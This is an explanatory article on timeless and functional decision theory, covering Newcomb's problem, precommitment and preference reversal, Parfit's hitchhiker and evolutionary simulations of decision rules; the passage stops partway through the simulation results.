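# Timeless decision theory and being a predictable agent across time

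## The question: can a person decide now how a later self will act?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010. An agent that follows it chooses as though it were setting the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever and whenever that computation runs. The theory grew out of puzzles in which someone forecasts what a person will do and acts on the forecast before the person chooses. It also applies to everyday choices. A person who faces the same temptation every afternoon is running roughly the same computation each time, and so may be able to choose today for all those afternoons.

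In March 2011, Zvi Mowshowitz posted *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. Mowshowitz credited the theory with ending a habit of daily snacks. A reader commented that deciding to be a TDT agent looked like deciding always to be predictable in certain ways, and that this "also requires trusting that future you will want to stick to that decision". The reader was thinking about a doughnut. Eating one now did not seem to determine what would happen on other days, the pleasure was certain while the weight gain was not, and people who cannot predict what they will want have little basis for planning.

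The remark claims both that adopting a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent may meet) makes the agent predictable and that the policy works only if the later self keeps to it. Being predictable is different from having a policy that works. Someone who gives in to a doughnut every morning is predictable but gains nothing by it, while someone who swears off doughnuts and never eats another has a policy that works, even if nobody would have predicted it. Another reader in the same exchange added that becoming a TDT agent is only partly a decision to be predictable, since it also involves noticing how predictable one already is.

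In the remark, the reader asks for trust that the later self will want to stick to the plan, but the later self may not have to want to. People sometimes carry out plans they have stopped liking, and sometimes they have arranged things so that it makes no difference whether they like the plan.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which a forecast of someone's choice matters a great deal. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a version in which a Predictor offers a person two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take box B alone or take both. The Predictor put the million in box B if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty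 if it expected the person to take both. By the time the person chooses, the Predictor has moved on to its next game, so the contents can no longer change. The person has watched it forecast correctly in a thousand such games.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a person chooses the act that would be the best news about the state of the world. People who follow EDT take only box B, because everyone who did so before them got a million dollars and everyone who took both boxes got a thousand.

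Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that a person should choose the act whose physical effects they expect to be best. People who follow it take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is in box B and taking both always yields $1,000 more. They get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B contains the million, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty.

The disagreement goes away if the decision is made the day before the forecast. Yudkowsky imagines people who have gained the ability to make resolutions that they later carry out automatically, with no chance to reconsider. A causal decision theorist with this ability would resolve to take only box B, because a resolution made before the Predictor makes its forecast does cause it to fill the box. Once the million was inside, the same agent would wish it could still take both boxes.

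So a CDT agent would resolve in advance to take one box, but takes both when it stands in front of them. It lacks dynamic consistency, which means choosing at the time of action what one would have chosen for that time in advance. The agent isn't weak-willed, and it values money equally on both days. It switches because its choice can no longer affect the prediction. If it can't bind itself to its resolution, the Predictor foresees that it will take both boxes, and the agent's predictability costs it nearly a million dollars.

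### Ulysses and the Sirens

Later selves more often abandon earlier plans because what people want has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always means to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes up, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence first. When both are far off, the saver values a comfortable retirement more than the indulgence. As the indulgence gets close, its value to the saver rises faster than the retirement's and overtakes it. Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of switch between two options, as one of them comes near, a preference reversal.

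The best-known story about coping with a reversal is that of Ulysses and the Sirens in Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe has warned Ulysses that men who hear the Sirens sing never get home. He wants to hear them anyway, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals his men to untie him, but they keep rowing, and two of them get up and add more rope.

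The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats the story as a choice among three outcomes. Before he sets out, Ulysses would most like to sail past unrestrained and reach home. His second preference is to reach home after some humiliation at the mast, and his last is to stay on the island for good. The first outcome is not really available to him, because he is certain that he will choose to stay once he hears the song. He therefore takes the second.

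Ulysses uses the ropes to precommit, which means taking a step in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) reports a strict definition from the philosopher Jon Elster, on which people commit themselves when they act now so that they will later have only some of the options they would otherwise have had. Looser arrangements serve much the same purpose. A reluctant saver can join a workplace scheme that deducts a contribution from each pay packet, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Someone who hates breaking promises can promise a friend to save.

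Precommitment can bring penalties and take away some of a person's freedom and dignity. It also means taking sides between an earlier and a later self. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking graduate students in international political economy how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both are their captain, and they give opposite orders. Homer's crew have two advantages, since the earlier order mentions the later one and tells them to ignore it, and the wax keeps them from hearing the song. A person alone at a desk has neither advantage, because whoever sits there at the time both gives the orders and carries them out.

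### One episode and then back to work

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, describes a smaller temptation that separates three ways of planning. A worker takes a coffee break and would like to stream an episode of a television show. Watching nothing means a dull break, but all the work gets done. Watching one episode means a pleasant break, and the work still gets done. Watching two means that it does not. The worker's preferences shift during the break and then shift back:

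| Time | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the break | One episode | None | Two episodes |
| After the first episode | Two episodes | One episode | None |
| After the second episode | One episode | None | Two episodes |

A naive chooser picks whichever plan looks best now and assumes the later self will carry it out. The naive worker sits down to watch one episode, but after finishing it prefers watching a second to stopping, and so ends up with the outcome they ranked last at the start.

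A sophisticated chooser forecasts what the later self will prefer and plans around the forecast. The worker reasons that after one episode they will want another and will watch it, so the only options are none and two. None is better, so the worker watches nothing. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist R. H. Strotz advised a person who cannot precommit to plan this way and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

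This is prudent, but the result is odd. The worker prefers one episode to none at all three times, yet ends up with none. Thoma compares skipping the first episode to a precommitment that requires a sacrifice. The worker gives up one episode to avoid watching a second, when stopping after the first would have achieved the same thing without the sacrifice.

The sophisticated worker's argument also assumes certainty about what will happen after the first episode. In a review of *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, the 2018 collection that includes Thoma's chapter, Pettigrew reports an objection from two other contributors, Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne. People sometimes resist temptation, so they should not be sure that they will give in. Peterson and Vallentyne would have them treat their later choices like any other uncertain event. Suppose that at the start of the break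 the worker values one episode at 10, none at 6 and two at 0. If the chance of stopping after one is *p*, then starting the show has an expected value of 10*p*, which beats the dull break when *p* is above 0.6. A worker who stops seven times in ten should therefore watch, but one who stops half the time should not. On this view, trust in one's future self is a probability, and a plan requires more of it when a lapse would be worse.

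A resolute chooser carries out an earlier plan even though they would now prefer to depart from it. The resolute worker watches one episode and goes back to work. The worker ranks this outcome first at the start of the break and would rank it first again later on, and reaches it without being restrained or giving up the episode. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that choosing against one's preferences to honour a plan seems to defy the very notion of preference. If a worker cares about sticking to plans, their preferences presumably already reflect this, so stopping is what they prefer, all things considered, and is not a case of resolute choice.

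The 2011 remark fits the sophisticated chooser best. If people always act on what they want at the time, trusting a later self to keep a plan means trusting it to want to keep it. But a later self can keep the plan while wanting something else if resolute choice is possible.

### Why a later self departs from the plan

The later self may have learned something. Suppose the worker finishes the first episode, checks the inbox and finds that the deadline has moved to next week. Watching another episode then breaks the plan but hardly defeats its purpose, and the worker of an hour ago would probably have agreed to it on hearing the news. Verbeek, who draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning, holds that plans are useful only if people leave them alone in the absence of new information, and that new information may be a reason to look at them again. One of the readers in the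 2011 exchange treated doughnuts in this spirit. Had skipping a 180-calorie doughnut led to 300 extra calories at lunch and dinner, the sensible response would have been to start eating doughnuts. (It turned out the other way round, and the reader ate more on doughnut days.)

The later self may also want something different. Verbeek retells the Ulysses story with an office worker who walks home past a bar called the Sirens while Penelope waits with dinner. In one version, his reason stays sound but he comes to value an evening with his friends above dinner and a good night's sleep. Under the orthodox theory of rational choice, it is then rational for him to go into the bar. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post argued that selves with different preferences are in effect different agents. Each would rather they both abstain from the garlic bread than both eat it, but most wants to eat while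 the other abstains, and the earlier self cannot force the later one to do anything.

Some changes of this kind are no threat. Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting but has noticed that slightly older boys start to like them. Mark can foresee his change as clearly as Ulysses can, but it would be silly to bind himself against it, because what is good for him really will be different at sixteen. Unlike Verbeek's Ulysses, who has grounds to distrust his judgement outside the bar, Mark has no such grounds to distrust his judgement at sixteen.

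The later self may also reason differently. In another version of Verbeek's story, the office worker still judges it better to go home but goes into the bar when his friends call. Verbeek doubts that a decision made earlier in the evening could help much here, since it would have to work through the powers of reason that have failed. This should particularly worry a TDT agent, which relies on its later self to carry out the same computation, because a person who is drunk or exhausted may not be carrying it out at all.

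A worker on a coffee break who thinks "I can finish the work tonight" may have new information, may be making an excuse for a changed preference, or may have miscalculated. During the break, the worker can find it hard to tell which.

The causal decision theorist in front of Newcomb's boxes abandons its earlier resolution for a different reason. It has learned nothing unexpected, still wants money and still reasons the same way, but CDT recommends one choice before the Predictor looks and another afterwards. A different decision rule could remove that conflict, and TDT is an attempt at such a rule. It is less clear how a new rule could help the worker at the coffee break, whose later self may apply it correctly but to different preferences.

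## How timeless decision theory chooses, and why it asks for no vow

A causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's boxes treats the choice as a physical event, taking one box or both, and asks what that event will cause. In Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the TDT agent instead treats itself as choosing the "logical output" of its computation, which every copy or simulation of it shares. Reasoning from beliefs and goals to an act is something like doing arithmetic. If a Predictor has already worked through the same reasoning, both should reach the same answer, no matter which went first.

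### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky explains the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Someone has inspected both, transistor by transistor, but hasn't done the multiplication. A reliable friend says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and the inspector thinks the two equally likely. If the inspector saw 669,186 on the calculator in Mongolia, they would know at once that the one on Neptune shows the same number.

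The calculators can't disagree unless one of them is broken, so nobody who trusted them would pay ten cents for a bet that won $100 if the one in Mongolia showed 669,186 and the one on Neptune showed 669,168. Ordinary causal diagrams, in which each node stands for a fact about the world and arrows run from causes to effects, have trouble with this. By their usual rules, a person who knows the complete starting state of two separate machines can learn nothing about one by watching the other. That would put the chance of seeing different numbers on the two screens at one in two.

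Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the unknown answer to the sum, with an arrow to each screen. The node stands for the inspector's ignorance of the arithmetic, which behaves like a common cause of what the two screens show. It isn't a physical object, and Yudkowsky warns against picturing a number that floats in space and pushes on transistors.

### The procedure

TDT treats an agent's own decision like the unknown answer to the sum. In Yudkowsky's example, Andy is a person who runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters make an exact copy of Andy, run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and place a million dollars in box B only if the copy takes box B alone. At 8 a.m. Andy makes the real choice, when nothing can change the boxes any more. A TDT agent in Andy's place would go about it like this:

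1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation. Andy's state at 7 a.m. has arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's own choice at 8. The copy's choice has an arrow to box B. The contents of box B and Andy's choice both have arrows to the payoff.
2. Add a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, which Andy doesn't know yet because he is still working it out.
3. Draw an arrow from this node to every place where the computation runs, which here means the copy's choice and Andy's. If a Predictor only models Andy, draw an arrow to the prediction instead, along with a probability that the prediction is right.
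4. Set the node to one possible output, such as "take only box B", and work out what would follow from it. Leave alone everything that doesn't depend on the node. Then do the same for "take both".
5. Calculate the expected utility of each output and return the one that scores highest.

EDT and CDT also end with an expected utility, which multiplies the utility *u* of each outcome *o* by a probability and adds up the results. The three theories differ in the probability they use for an act *a*:

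- EDT: Σ *u*(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)
- CDT: Σ *u*(*o*) × P(*o* | do(*a*))
- TDT: Σ *u*(*o*) × P(this computation outputs *a* □→ *o*)

The upright bar means "given", so EDT uses the chance of an outcome given that the agent has done *a*. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks the difference between seeing and doing. Seeing a wet pavement makes it more likely that it has rained, but pouring a bucket of water over the pavement doesn't. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe how CDT evaluates an act by cutting every arrow that leads into the act's node, setting the node's value directly, and working out what changes downstream.

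The boxed arrow in the TDT formula means "if this were so, that would follow". TDT also sets a node by hand, but that node is the output of the computation, which is upstream of both Andy's choice and the copy's. So when a TDT agent in Andy's position imagines taking both boxes, the copy takes both as well, whereas when a causal theorist imagines it, the copy may still have taken one.

Andy's computation has only one possible output, so all but one of the worlds he imagines are impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this and thinks it is true of every decision. He objects to CDT because its followers consider a world they can already see is impossible, in which two runs of the same computation give different answers. A TDT agent considers only worlds that could be real as far as it knows before it finishes thinking.

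### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

A Predictor doesn't have to run an exact copy. In a story Yudkowsky recalls, the young Gauss's teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss saw that the answer was 5,050 without adding them one at a time. A Predictor might find a similar short cut to someone's choice, leaving out details such as the colour of the walls. Short cuts sometimes go wrong, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Suppose the predictor is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two, and the agent wants as much money as possible on average.

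A TDT agent works out the expected payoff of each output its computation could give. If the output is "take only box B", there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and put $1,000,000 in the box, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If the output is "take both", the agent gets $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when it is wrong, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B, which has the higher expected payoff.

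An EDT agent does the same calculation and makes the same choice, because taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full.

A CDT agent starts with some probability *q* that box B is already full, and *q* stays the same whatever the agent does. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the value of *q*. Agents who reason this way receive $11,000 on average.

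It isn't obvious how a CDT agent should estimate *q*. Suppose it sets *q* at 63% because box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games. Yudkowsky adds a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 at five for one that box B is full. The bet appears to be worth 0.63 × $500 − $100, a gain of $215, so the agent presses the button. But the predictor almost certainly predicted that the agent would take both boxes, so box B is almost certainly empty and the agent will lose its $100. To avoid this mistake, a CDT agent has to work out what it is going to do before it estimates what is in the box.

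How good does the predictor have to be? If the accuracy is *p*, taking one box pays better when

1,000,000*p* > 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time is barely better than a coin, and that is enough because the prize in box B is a thousand times the sum in box A. With smaller prizes the bar is higher. If box B might contain only $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

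### McClennen's game and the price of commitment

The procedure has no step in which the agent makes a resolution. Yudkowsky thinks this is an advantage, and argues this using a game from a 1985 paper by the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first, then Column. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
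| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column gets one more point by playing U. Row can see this and plays D, which gets 2 against U, while No-D would get only 1. They finish with 2 each, although No-D and No-U would have given Row 4 and Column 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have a move that scores higher whatever the other does, but here only Column has one. Row would play No-D if Column could be relied on to answer with No-U, and McClennen concludes that Column's own habit of maximizing is to blame.

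Column could use a device that rules out U. If the device reduced Column's payoff by 0.2, Column would end up with 2.8, better than 2 but worse than the 3 that a resolute Column would get without it, provided Row could tell that Column was resolute. Yudkowsky, following McClennen, describes precommitment as a retreat to second-best, and Ulysses does the same when he gives up his freedom and some of his dignity.

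McClennen's one-person example is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. Many of the same people would rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. But the second pair of options is the same as the first, except that there is only a 34% chance of getting to play.

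Yudkowsky shows how to make money from someone with these preferences. At noon, the roll of a hundred-sided die determines whether the game goes ahead. If it does, a switch determines at 12:05 whether the player gets the sure $2,400 or the gamble on $2,500. Before noon, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the game goes ahead, the player pays another penny to move it back, and has then spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started.

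McClennen's remedy is resolute choice, which avoids spending resources on commitment. Yudkowsky thinks it is even better to decide in a way that gives the same answer early and late, so the agent needs no resolution. This saves mental effort and also helps an agent that gets no warning. A resolute causal theorist has to resolve to take one box before the Predictor moves. One who first encounters Newcomb's problem afterwards sees no point in resolving anything, but a TDT agent can still work out that it should take one box.

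### Does it matter when the agent decides?

Causal theorists can reply that Newcomb's problem isn't like Ulysses or the Allais paradox. Ulysses ties himself up because he expects his preferences to change. Column's preferences stay the same. Column always most wants Row to play No-D and then to answer that with U, and pays for a commitment only to change what Row does. Similarly, a CDT agent who resolves in advance to take one box hasn't changed its preferences. On this view, resolving before the forecast and choosing after it are separate decisions, because only the first can influence the Predictor, and an agent can sensibly make one and not the other.

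Yudkowsky answers with a test called time-invariance. A problem is time-invariant if, given what an agent will do and when, the agent fares the same whether it decided early or late, ignoring the cost of committing. An agent who would pay to decide early in such a problem is dynamically inconsistent.

Newcomb's problem is time-invariant because the Predictor forecasts both people who choose on the spot and people who resolved a week earlier, and one-boxers of either kind get the million. McClennen's game may not be time-invariant, because if Row can't tell what Column privately intends, a Column who commits in public does better than one who only makes a mental resolution. If Row disbelieves the resolution and plays D, a Column who sticks to No-U gets 1, the worst payoff available. Yudkowsky suggests that Column would be wiser to resolve to play No-U only if Row plays No-D.

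A causal theorist could still object that someone who resolves early to take one box causes the million to be there, while someone who decides on the spot only receives it. Yudkowsky responds by putting EDT through the same test.

In a problem called Newcomb's Soda, volunteers drink one of two sodas without knowing which, and later choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate, and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate-inducing soda gets a million dollars at the end of the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Half the volunteers drink each soda. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

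With the ice cream in front of it, an EDT agent treats choosing chocolate as strong evidence that it will get the million. It values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $101,000, so it eats the chocolate. If the same agent can commit itself before anyone hands out the sodas, its commitment is no evidence about which soda it will get, and its chance of the million is one half either way. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so it commits to vanilla.

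A volunteer who eats vanilla gets the same payoff whether they decided before or after drinking the soda. The problem is therefore time-invariant, and EDT is dynamically inconsistent because it switches flavours between the two times. An evidential theorist might reply that the decision provides different evidence at each time. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects this defence should also reject the causal theorist's defence that a decision has different effects at different times. This argument works against causal theorists who criticise EDT for switching flavours. It is weaker against those who criticise EDT for acting as though eating chocolate could change which soda the volunteer drank, because they can keep that objection and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

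A TDT agent chooses vanilla at both times. Whoever hands out the sodas doesn't work through the agent's reasoning, so the diagram has no arrow from the agent's computation to the soda. TDT therefore gives the same answer as EDT about the boxes and the same answer as CDT about the ice cream. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three said they would take one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate first. The sample is small, but it shows that people can take one box without following EDT.

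Yudkowsky has another argument against CDT that doesn't rely on time-invariance. Suppose that in 10% of games the Predictor waits to see which boxes the agent takes before filling box B. A CDT agent who doesn't know which kind of game this is will take one box, since a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 payoff is worth far more than $1,000. The Predictor foresees this, so the agent gets the million in either kind of game. Now suppose that, before the Predictor does anything, a friend offers to tell the agent which kind it is. Nine times in ten, the agent would then take both boxes and get $1,000, so hearing the answer cuts the expected payoff from $1,000,000 to $100,900. The agent should therefore be willing to pay almost $900,000 to avoid learning a true and relevant fact.

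### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

A CDT agent would often want to change its own decision rule if it could. Yudkowsky calls a rule reflectively consistent when agents who use it don't wish they had a different one. Suppose a CDT agent can edit its own program and expects to play Newcomb's game next week. Like a resolution made before the forecast, an instruction to take only box B would cause the Predictor to fill the box, so the agent should add it according to its own causal reasoning.

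An agent that doesn't know what kind of predictor it will meet needs something more general. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent, Reena, who can resolve to do whatever another agent, Gloria, would do. Gloria works out how well each type of chooser would do in a given problem, then chooses as the most successful type would. Yudkowsky designed TDT to give Gloria's answers wherever the agent fully understands the problem.

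The argument covers problems in which an agent's payoff depends on what it decides, or on what others expect it to decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. Without this restriction, it would be easy to make any theory look bad. A superintelligence might read a parent's mind and threaten to kill the parent's child unless the parent picks a box by alphabetical order. A parent who could rewrite their own mind to think alphabetically should do so, but this wouldn't be a point in favour of alphabetical order. Newcomb's Predictor, in Yudkowsky's version, cares only about which boxes people take. (Nozick's original predictor was fussier and left box B empty for anyone likely to decide by tossing a coin.)

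Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher James Joyce's defense of causal theorists. Joyce's Rachel takes both boxes and admits that she would be better off as the kind of person who takes one, like her friend Irene. But she says she envies Irene's options, not her choice, because by the time they choose, Irene can get a million dollars and Rachel can't. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel's only wish about herself is to be someone who takes one box, and she can choose which boxes to take. Still, he doesn't claim to have proved CDT irrational. He concedes that nobody has a formal method for comparing whole decision rules, so the argument has to proceed one problem at a time.

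A CDT agent that rewrites itself would also change its choice only in games where the Predictor has yet to examine it. Suppose it rewrites itself on Tuesday, after one Predictor examined it on Monday and before another examines it on Wednesday. It has reason to set itself to take one box in the game with Wednesday's Predictor, because the rewrite can affect what that Predictor puts in the box. It will set itself to take both boxes in the game with Monday's Predictor, because the rewrite can't affect what that Predictor has already done. If Monday's Predictor foresaw this, the agent gets $1,000 from that game, where a TDT agent would have got $1 million.

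Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT implies that someone who can reprogram one of the agents after the copying should make it defect, but someone writing the program before the copying should make it cooperate.

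So Reena goes too far if she resolves to copy Gloria in every problem, because CDT gives her no reason to do so when the prediction has already been made. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that a causal agent that rewrites itself ends up with a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT". Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent playing for humanity, with a device in box B that might save the Earth from a black hole. The agent agrees that it would have been better to change its way of deciding beforehand, regrets not having thought of it, and takes both boxes.

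TDT isn't reflectively consistent in every case either. A commenter on *Ingredients* proposed a game in which someone submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT. The TDT programs know what the newcomer runs, but each has an even chance of facing it or another TDT program and can't tell which. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the newcomer runs CDT and always defects, a TDT program can expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the newcomer gets 6, whereas a newcomer running TDT would get only 5. So even a TDT agent should submit a CDT program. Yudkowsky answered that the case falls outside the class of problems that the claim of reflective consistency covers, because the other programs respond to how the newcomer decides as well as to what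 it does.

### Predictable without a promise

A TDT agent facing Newcomb's boxes works the problem out from scratch and takes one box, even if it has never heard of the problem before. It doesn't treat an earlier promise as a reason to act, as a person keeping their word does. Its earlier self would have reached the same answer the day before, and a good Predictor did reach it, because all of them work on the same question in the same way.

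Such an agent is predictable in the way a working calculator is, since anyone who can do the sum knows what the screen will show. The earlier self can predict the later self's choice by doing the same reasoning. A vow would add nothing, because the earlier self only has to trust that the later self will face the same question and get it right, not that it will feel bound.

In functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor, Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on it. For example, two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048 should both show 7,336, even if their designs differ. A predictor with an accurate mental model of an agent is, in effect,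 computing the agent's decision function too. An FDT agent takes one box for the same reason as a TDT agent, and it doesn't need binding precommitments because it can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

Working out which processes share a function can be hard. *Ingredients* says that TDT has gaps where one computation is only loosely related to another or reasons about it in general terms. It also says that Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) may have helped solve a different open problem. Yudkowsky also calls the 2010 paper's treatment of imperfect predictors "somewhat ad-hoc". Drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to a fallible forecast gives sensible answers when the forecast's accuracy is known, as in the 99% case, but the paper has no general method for finding that accuracy.

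Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent doesn't imagine its function giving one output today and another tomorrow "on the same input". Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by X", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, in which every number is filled in. Only a computation has a single fixed answer. The worker on the coffee break may run the same algorithm before and after the first episode, but with different preferences as input, so it is a different computation with a different answer.

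## What an agent gains and loses when others can predict it

It's hard to say why Newcomb's Predictor would want to hand out millions of dollars, but the predictor in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has an ordinary motive. A traveller is dying in the desert with no cash. A driver who cares only about money offers a ride into town for $1,000, which the traveller would have to withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. Nobody could make the traveller pay at that point, but the driver is very good at spotting lies. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver detects them with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

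### From the desert to the cash machine

The driver first predicts whether the traveller will pay, then either gives the ride or drives off. If they reach town, the traveller decides at the cash machine whether to pay. The ride is over by then, so the traveller's choice can't affect it.

A CDT agent knows that it will keep its money when it reaches the cash machine, because it will already be safe and paying will cause nothing good. So it can't sincerely promise in the desert to pay. It says yes anyway, and the driver sees that it is lying and leaves it to die. An EDT agent does no better, although it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It does so because it can't see what is in box B, which makes taking one box good news. At the cash machine it already knows what the driver predicted, so paying would bring no further good news.

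The online explainer *Parfit's Hitchhiker* casts the psychologist Paul Ekman, who studied fleeting facial expressions, as the driver. The output of the traveller's computation in town determines both whether the traveller pays and what the traveller expects to do, and this expectation shows in the traveller's face. The driver can ask follow-up questions such as "Have you really thought through what you'll do?" to catch someone who is trying to think one thing now but expects to think another later.

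A TDT agent at the cash machine reasons that if its computation had the output "refuse", it would have died in the desert. Refusing therefore scores very badly, and it pays. FDT gives the same answer. (Whether someone already standing in town may reason this way, knowing that the rescue has happened, is a harder question.)

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents would both gladly bind themselves to pay if they could. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They also defend paying on the grounds that agents who pay get out of the desert, while those who refuse mostly don't. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still say that paying is a mistake once the traveller is in town, just as Joyce's Rachel admits that one-boxers get richer. Both sides agree that payers do better when the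 driver is a good judge.

### How good a judge must the driver be?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't calculate how accurate the driver has to be, but it takes only a few lines of algebra. Count death in the desert as zero. Let *V* be the value of the rescue, *c* the fare, and *p* the probability that the driver forecasts correctly, whether the traveller is a payer or a refuser. A payer gets a ride with probability *p* and ends up with *V* − *c*. A refuser gets one only when the driver makes a mistake, and then keeps the whole of *V*. Paying is better when

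*p*(*V* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*V*

which rearranges to *p* > *V*/(2*V* − *c*). With *V* at $1,000,000 and *c* at $1,000, the threshold is about 50.03%. It rises with the fare. If the driver wanted $500,000, the forecast would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time, and for a fare of $900,000 the figure is about 91%.

If the driver tosses a coin to decide who gets a ride, a payer can expect $499,500 and a refuser $500,000. The resolve to pay then costs $500 on average, because it has no influence on the driver's choice.

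*Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that even a fairly good reader of faces would matter to someone whose life was at stake. The formula uses the same *p* for everybody, but another online post, *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, objects that real predictors are unlikely to be equally accurate about every kind of agent. To allow for this, suppose the driver would trust a particular traveller with probability *a* if the traveller were going to pay and *b* if not. Paying is better when *a*(*V* − *c*) > *bV*, which at these stakes requires *a* to be only about 0.1% larger than *b*. It therefore makes sense to be a payer even if the driver is very bad at detecting lies and trusts 95% of payers and 94% of refusers. A practised liar whose face reveals nothing has no such reason to pay, because *a* and *b* are equal for that traveller.

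### Commitment without a contract

A CDT agent in the desert would pay a lot for a contract that the driver could see and a court would enforce. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, finds it odd that a rational agent should have to pay for fewer options. An FDT agent needs no contract, because it expects to freely choose to pay and the driver can see that expectation. Topper calls this "costless commitment". If the predictor is accurate, an FDT agent can assume its decision process is as visible as a public promise.

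Topper compares this to reputation. In ordinary game theory, people who play the same game repeatedly may cooperate today so that others will trust them tomorrow. If others can partly see a person's plans, someone who plans to cheat can lose their trust in the current round, even if they will never meet again.

Topper adds that costless commitment is a matter of degree. In the hitchhiker case, a traveller with a contract that the driver trusts completely is sure of $999,000. Without a contract, an FDT agent can expect $989,010 if the driver is right 99% of the time, and $699,300 if the driver is right only 70% of the time, as in Topper's version of the story. At 70%, a traveller who would refuse to pay can expect only $300,000, but the FDT agent would still pay up to $299,700 for the contract. Acting as one would have promised to act replaces a contract's role in making the signer perform,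 but not its role in convincing the other side.

### Topper's simulated populations

Topper built a computer simulation in which agents that follow different rules play games. In each generation, the program copies 1% of the population, removes 1%, and gives 0.1% a random type. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always defect (as CDT recommends here), a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8 points, against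 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they go on to take over the population.

FDT agents need a reasonably good signal to do this. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they never found it worth cooperating and spread at the same rate as defectors. They began to win at about 65% accuracy.

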